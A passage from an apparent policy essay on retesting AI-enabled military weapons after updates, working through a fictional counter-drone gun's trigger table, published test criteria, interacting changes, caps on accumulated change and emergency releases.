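| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate release | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Two days of tests | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ten weeks of tests | 7 | 0 | 7 |

With these invented numbers, the full campaign is the worst choice and the short test is the best. But if the update has a 30 percent chance of a fault and the short test catches only a quarter of faults, the short test leads to 9.2 expected deaths, compared with 7 for the full campaign. Those figures could fit a heavily retrained model used in a place for which the programme has few test images. The calculation also treats all deaths alike, although delay may mostly kill soldiers while a faulty drone may mostly kill civilians. Many people would not accept simply trading one against the other, and the law of war does not excuse an unlawful attack because it saved soldiers elsewhere.

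Less testing may not speed up adoption, since a drone that arrives ten weeks early may still go unused. Schmidt and Guertin point out that commanders hesitate to rely on a weapon whose limits they don't know.

### Faster ways to retest

Officials can approve certain changes in advance, as the FDA does with its change control plans, which is one way to avoid waiting for them later. The counter-drone task force is developing a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures to speed up weapon safety reviews. A reviewer could then reuse another service's analysis, but would have to check that it covered the same version and a similar use. The September memorandum also calls for a single process to grant authorisations to operate in days or weeks instead of months for systems that have already passed testing.

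Automated tests, such as nightly runs on stored images, can shorten testing, but Schmidt and Guertin warn that automated testing under realistic combat conditions is much less mature. The Joint Simulation Environment, which tests the F-35 fighter in simulated combat, worked well only after its developers abandoned the first design and started again. By the time it was operational, the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 F-35s. A drone programme should therefore start building its simulator long before it needs quick test results.

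AI can also write code faster than people can review it. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a Pentagon instruction that took effect on September 8 treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Software teams must also record which models, versions and important datasets they used to generate or test the code. Those records would help testers trace a change, but a tired reviewer with 200 edits to approve may not catch many errors.

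The remaining option is an emergency release, in which the unit uses the update while testers finish their work. Schmidt and Guertin suggest something similar when they propose fielding small updates alongside proven systems in a controlled and reversible way. For the drone, the rule might allow a release on these terms:

- the new version has passed the automated tests of recognition and the interlocks;
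- only six drones carry it, and a supervisor approves each attack;
- testers begin the remaining tests the same day;
- after 14 days, unless the new version has passed, the drones return to the previous one, or stay on the ground if it is no longer safe.

The release should expire automatically, because otherwise a busy programme could renew it every fortnight and turn it into a routine waiver. It should expire between missions, so that no drone changes software in flight.

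Withdrawing an emergency release also doesn't reverse the damage it has already done. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in a little over an hour, but the computers that had already crashed still needed repair. A unit can restore a drone's old software just as quickly, but it can't undo an attack, so limits on where the drone flies and who approves its targets have to be in place before the first mission with the new version.

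## A trigger table worked through on six updates

A fictional gun that defends a desert base against small drones illustrates how a full set of triggers might work. Its trigger table is not an existing rule, and a real programme would have to replace every number with its own.

The gun has the same main parts as the launcher-hunting drone, with a radar and a camera as its sensors. If its detection model labels a flying object a hostile drone with at least 0.95 confidence, the engagement logic starts an engagement. An operator then has four seconds to press a stop button before the gun fires. Interlocks on a separate processor prevent the gun from firing into forbidden sectors.

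The full test takes 40 days:

| Level | What testers do | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | Run stored clips of drones, birds and aircraft through the model | 2 |
| Bench | Feed simulated signals to the real computers, and check timing, interlocks and the stop button | 6 |
| Crew | Watch operators in a simulator deal with right and wrong labels | 8 |
| Range | Run six live trials of four days each | 24 |

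The range trials cover single drones, groups of drones, harmless traffic, poor visibility, stopped engagements, and a complete defence of the base by day and night.

Officials allow one false engagement, in which the gun fires at a harmless object such as a bird or a friendly drone, every 100 days. About ten harmless objects a day come within range, so the limit is one in 1,000, or ten in 10,000. In the original tests, the gun started engagements against 16 of every 10,000 harmless objects. Operators stopped 12 of those engagements before the gun fired, which left four false engagements.

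### The table

The numbers are days of testing. Testers repeat all the tests in the row that an update falls under, unless the programme has evidence to justify a smaller repeat. If an update falls under two rows, they run every test listed in either row.

| Kind of change | Images | Bench | Crew | Range | Evidence for a smaller repeat | Who approves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Display | 0 | 2 | 8 | 4: complete defence | Only an item's appearance changes, and operators don't use it to decide whether to stop the gun | Programme office |
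| Code | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8: stopped engagements, complete defence | Tracing shows that the edit cannot affect recognition, firing or the stop button | Programme office and independent tester |
| Settings | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8: harmless traffic, complete defence | Testers have already covered the new value on the installed version | Programme office and independent tester |
| Model or training data | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12: single drones, harmless traffic, complete defence | The new model's decisions differ on at most 2 in 10,000 harmless clips and 1 in 100 drone clips | Programme office and independent tester, with legal advice |
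| Hardware | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8: poor visibility, complete defence | The new part gives the same outputs at the same speed | Programme office and independent tester |
| Target class | 2 | 6 | 8 | 24: all six | The new target belongs to an approved class, so only the model changes | Programme office and independent tester, after legal review |
| Operating conditions | 2 | 6 | 8 | 24: all six | Every condition, including traffic, is within the tested limits | Programme office and independent tester, after legal review |
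| Degree of human control | 2 | 6 | 8 | 24: all six | Operators only gain control | Senior officials, after legal review, if operators lose control |

The model row leaves out two bench days because the interlocks run separately from the model and receive the same kinds of message from any version of it.

### The six updates

The first update corrects the map symbol for a water tower, which the display showed as a radio mast. File hashes confirm that only one image file changed. Operators don't use the tower to decide whether to stop the gun, so testers spend half a day checking the display and half a day asking operators to read it. The programme office approves the change. If the symbol had marked friendly drones, operators might have learned to rely on the wrong symbol, and the full display row, which takes 14 days, would have applied.

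Next, engineers retrain the detector with 5,000 images of a new enemy drone. The target class stays the same, because officials have already approved small hostile drones, but retraining could have changed any of the model's outputs. Testers repeat every test in the table's model row, which takes 26 days, and choose operators who know the old model's mistakes for the crew tests. False starts, in which the gun begins to engage a harmless object, rise from 16 to 28 in 10,000. Operators still stop three in four, leaving seven false engagements per 10,000, within the limit of ten. The programme office and the tester therefore approve the new model after a legal adviser considers whether it differs materially from the old one.

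The engineers then compress the retrained detector to fit a cheaper chip, which changes both the model and the hardware. On the new chip, the detector's decisions differ from the full-size version's on 2 in 10,000 harmless clips and 1 in 200 drone clips, with similar results in dust and at dusk. This meets the condition for skipping the tests in the model row, so testers repeat only those in the hardware row, which takes 16 days.

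A condition of 99 percent agreement would have been far too loose, because the compressed detector could have met it while deciding differently on 100 of every 10,000 harmless clips. If all 100 were new false starts, the total would have risen from 28 to 128.

Commanders also want to lower the confidence needed to fire from 0.95 to 0.90, because the gun has not fired at some real drones that scored just under the threshold. Nobody has tested a value below 0.95, so testers repeat all the tests in the settings row, which takes 16 days. They do this while another team retrains the detector, and they use the original model because it is still in service. At the lower threshold, the model makes 32 false starts in 10,000. Operators stop 24, leaving eight false engagements, and the programme office and the tester approve the change.

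The fifth update moves the unchanged gun to a coastal town with civil air traffic. About 200 harmless objects a day come within range there, or 20,000 in 100 days. Even if the gun recognised them as well as it did in the desert, it would fire at eight of them in that time, when the limit is one. Some would be light aircraft with people on board, and officials would need a much stricter limit for those.

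The programme should do this arithmetic before it books a test range. Even if it reduces the risk, such as by requiring an operator to approve every shot, it still needs the full 40 days. The old bench results are not enough, because those tests simulated at most 20 objects at once and 60 might be in view in the town. Approval requires a legal review as well as the usual signatures, and the town's air traffic authority should have to agree.

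Finally, commanders ask to remove the operator's power to stop an engagement. Every false start would then become a false engagement, so even the original version would exceed the limit, with 16 in 10,000. The gun would need a better detector to have a reasonable chance of passing.

Repeating the same 40 days of tests would also test this change poorly. For a weapon with a supervisor, the Department of Defense recommends testing whether the system alerts the person to anomalies and whether the person responds well. Without a supervisor, testers focus on whether the weapon makes accurate decisions within its commander's intent, and they may need more realistic scenarios. The eight crew days should therefore go to new tests, and testing should take at least 40 days in total.

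To design those tests, the programme could use system-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding unsafe commands and interactions as well as broken parts. The same guidebook describes a team that applied it to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. For example, the procedures for handing control between the person and the software were sometimes ambiguous.

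Removing the stop button would require a legal review and approval from senior officials, because the gun would lose its exemption as an operator-supervised base defence.

| Update | Images | Bench | Crew | Range | Total days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected map symbol | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Retrained detector | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 26 |
| Compressed detector | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
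| Lower threshold | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Move to the town | 2 | 6 | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| No stop button | 2 | 6 | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| All six | 10 | 24.5 | 28.5 | 76 | 139 |

Retesting the whole system after each of the six updates would take 240 days, so using the table saves 101 days, or 42 percent. All the saving comes from the four updates to the gun's software and hardware, which take 59 days instead of 160. These figures leave out the work of tracing changes and keeping records, which would reduce the saving.

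### How published criteria compare

No armed force seems to have published a table like this for an autonomous weapon. The closest American equivalent is probably a matrix from Gilmore (2010), in *Guidelines for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information and Business Systems*. Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, wanted testers to rate how likely each risk of a software release was and how much it would harm the mission:

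| Likelihood | Minimal harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likely | Independent test | Full test | Full test |
| Possible | Existing data | Independent test | Full test |
| Negligible | Existing data | Existing data | Independent test |

"Existing data" meant that the independent testers relied mainly on developmental tests and similar events. An independent test put typical users in realistic conditions to examine particular risks, and a full test covered everything. Each capability's highest-rated risk determined its level of testing. If testers were unsure how likely a risk was, they had to rate it high. They also had to require at least an independent test for any change that users could not reverse. The test office approved the detailed plan only for full tests. Its earlier guidelines (DOT&E, 2003) allowed it to delegate both testing and fielding decisions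 when the risk was moderate or lower.

Gilmore excluded weapons, reasoning that this approach was unlikely to help where so many risks involve loss of life. Any change that affects when the gun fires could kill someone, so testers would rate the harm as severe. If they rated the likelihood as "possible", every update except the map symbol change would need a full test, for a total of 201 days. The trigger table takes 139 days because its rows depend on both the worst possible outcome and which earlier results a change has put in doubt.

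The matrix is no longer in force. The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), a manual that also covers software inside weapons, replaced Gilmore's guidelines. It still requires testers to base the level of testing on risk, but its only table lists tests by phase of software development. The table places regression tests in the build phase but doesn't show whether a lower firing threshold needs a range trial. The companion manual on AI leaves each programme to set its own criteria for such decisions.

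In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense says that if developers keep critical and noncritical software separate, changes to critical modules need comprehensive tests and other changes need only limited ones. This rule would work for the water-tower symbol. But the firing threshold might be a number in a settings file, so a programme would have to classify that file as critical too.

The US Coast Guard's *USCG Combat System Certification Policy* (2018) contains a criterion that applies to real weapons. It covers the weapons on the service's ships, along with the sensors and computers that support them. Before final certification, an official can authorise limited use of a ship's combat system. That authorisation remains valid after a software update or a replacement part if three conditions are met:

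- the new version has been through testing and quality control;
- tests show that the functions, capabilities and interfaces of the affected element have not changed;
- the element keeps its own certification.

Designated technical experts decide whether a replacement part qualifies.

The map symbol would meet this standard, and the compressed detector probably would. The retrained detector would not, because it recognises a drone that the old one did not. The lower threshold is harder to classify because the gun would have the same functions and interfaces but fire on weaker evidence. A programme that borrowed the criterion should specify that this counts as a changed capability. The criterion determines only whether someone must renew the authorisation, not how many tests to repeat.

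The policy is more useful on what makes a tester independent. The US Coast Guard requires its review panels to include Navy experts who did not help develop the system and work outside the organisations that develop and manage it. Someone outside the development organisation must also control the panel's budget. The gun's independent tester should meet the same conditions, especially the one on budget control, because a programme office that pays for the tests can shorten them by cutting funding, without having to overrule the tester.

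### Two safe updates that are unsafe together

Suppose a technician installs both the retrained detector and the lower threshold. Both changes passed their tests, but each team tested only its own change on the original gun.

The new enemy drone has long, thin wings, and retraining has raised the model's scores for soaring birds. Only a few birds score above 0.95, so the retrained model made just 12 more false starts than the original. But another 84 in every 10,000 harmless objects score between 0.90 and 0.95. These had no effect while the threshold was 0.95, and the team that lowered the threshold never saw them because the original model scored only 16 objects in that range.

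| Installed version | False starts per 10,000 | False engagements per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, threshold 0.95 | 16 | 4 |
| Retrained model, threshold 0.95 | 28 | 7 |
| Original model, threshold 0.90 | 32 | 8 |
| Retrained model, threshold 0.90 | 112 | 28 |

The combination produces 28 false engagements, almost three times the permitted number. Adding the two increases to the original four would have predicted 11. The figure of 28 may be too low, because it assumes that operators still stop three in four false starts when they face seven times as many.

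In the coastal town, this version would fire at about 56 harmless objects in 100 days, or about 224 without the stop button.

*Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a handbook for Air Force testers, defines a complex system as one in which understanding how the parts interact matters as much as understanding each part. The Pentagon's AI manual similarly says that when a weapon has several models, testers must consider their combined results. But this gun has only one model, which interacts with a number in a settings file.

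The table therefore needs a rule that testers test each update on the exact version troops will use. If two teams work in parallel, the team that finishes last has to repeat the affected tests with both changes installed. In this case, two days of running stored clips would have revealed the 112 false starts. Testers could also count the scores just below the firing threshold whenever a model changes, which would warn them if lowering it had become dangerous.

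Another solution is to test related updates as a package. The retraining, the compression and the lower threshold take 58 days to test separately. Tested together, they would need two days of image tests, six days of bench tests, eight days of tests with crews and four range trials, or 32 days in all. But a failure would be harder to trace, and the base would have to wait for the whole package to pass before the gun could recognise the new drone.

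Retraining could cause a problem after the move to the town that testing on more images of the same kind would not reveal. Suppose the enemy's new drone is a commercial model. In the desert, almost every drone of that model that approaches the base is hostile, so the engineers label all 5,000 images as hostile. In the town, a wedding photographer might fly the same model. The detector would identify the model correctly, the test would record that as a correct answer, and the gun would fire at the photographer's drone. The labels in the test set were right only for the desert, so somebody has to review them before the move.

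### A cap on accumulated changes

Small losses can add up even if testers always use the installed version, so the decision to skip the model row should depend on comparing each new model with the version that last passed a full test. Similarly, one of Gilmore's questions for testers is how much the system has changed in total since its last full operational test.

A cap can be based on the remaining safety margin. The original gun caused four false engagements per 10,000 and the limit is ten, so it had a margin of six. Retraining used three of the six, and the lower threshold, tested alone, used four. If the programme had added these up, the total of seven would have exceeded the margin, even if nobody had thought about soaring birds.

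But addition would not always catch an interaction. If lowering the threshold on the original model had used only two, the total would have been nine, but the combination could still have produced 28. The cap should therefore be well below the full margin.

Suppose that once updates have used half the margin, the programme requires a whole-system retest before any further change to recognition or firing. Retraining alone reaches that point, so the compressed detector would need 40 days of testing instead of 16. The total for the six updates would rise from 139 to 163 days, still about a third less than six full retests.

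Updates could use up the margin for false engagements, but they could also make the gun slower or worse at finding drones, so each limit in the safety case needs its own cap. Capping the number of partial retests in a row would cover effects that nobody measures.

### Periodic retests

A cap applies only when testers can see an effect, so the programme also needs a full retest once a year to look for effects they missed. Suppose the gun has 12 small updates a year, each needing a 15-day partial retest. The partial retests would take 180 days, and a 40-day annual full retest would bring the total to 220. Full retests after every update would take 480 days in total, more than a year.

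The annual test should include more than the original trials. The Department of Defense notes that many of the worst failures of autonomous systems are very rare, and recommends testing fielded weapons in difficult scenarios and against teams that try to make them fail. For the gun, such a team might fly a friendly drone along an enemy's usual route or send several targets at once from behind a flock of birds. The original trials are still needed to compare the current gun with earlier versions, so the programme would probably need a few extra days for the new trials.

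If the gun gets a full retest for another reason, such as the move to the town, the year can restart from that date.

### When nobody knows how far a change reaches

If the company that makes the radar sends new internal software without disclosing what it changed, the default should be a full retest. A programme manager could assign the update to the code row, at 24 days, but that row leaves out four range trials on the assumption that engineers know roughly what the edit does, which they don't in this case.

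Gilmore's instruction to rate uncertain risks high supports this rule. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* also recommends the precautionary principle, under which states would respond to disputed or unknown effects with caution, pause and review. Modular designs need this caution too. The Pentagon's autonomy guidebook warns that modular architecture can obscure growing dependencies between components, so engineers may be overconfident about how far a change reaches.

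The default also gives the programme a reason to investigate further. If five days of tracing had an even chance of reducing a 40-day retest to 16 days, it would save an average of 12 days of retesting, or seven days after subtracting the time spent tracing.

However, the rule gives developers a reason to hide uncertainty. A developer who admits not knowing what a change affects gets a 40-day test, while one who confidently names a single component may get a 16-day test. The independent tester should therefore decide whether the tracing is good enough, and should check the evidence for leaving components out as well as the list of those included. If the tester and the developer disagree, the gun should get the full retest, and the base can keep using the last approved version in the meantime unless that version has become unsafe.
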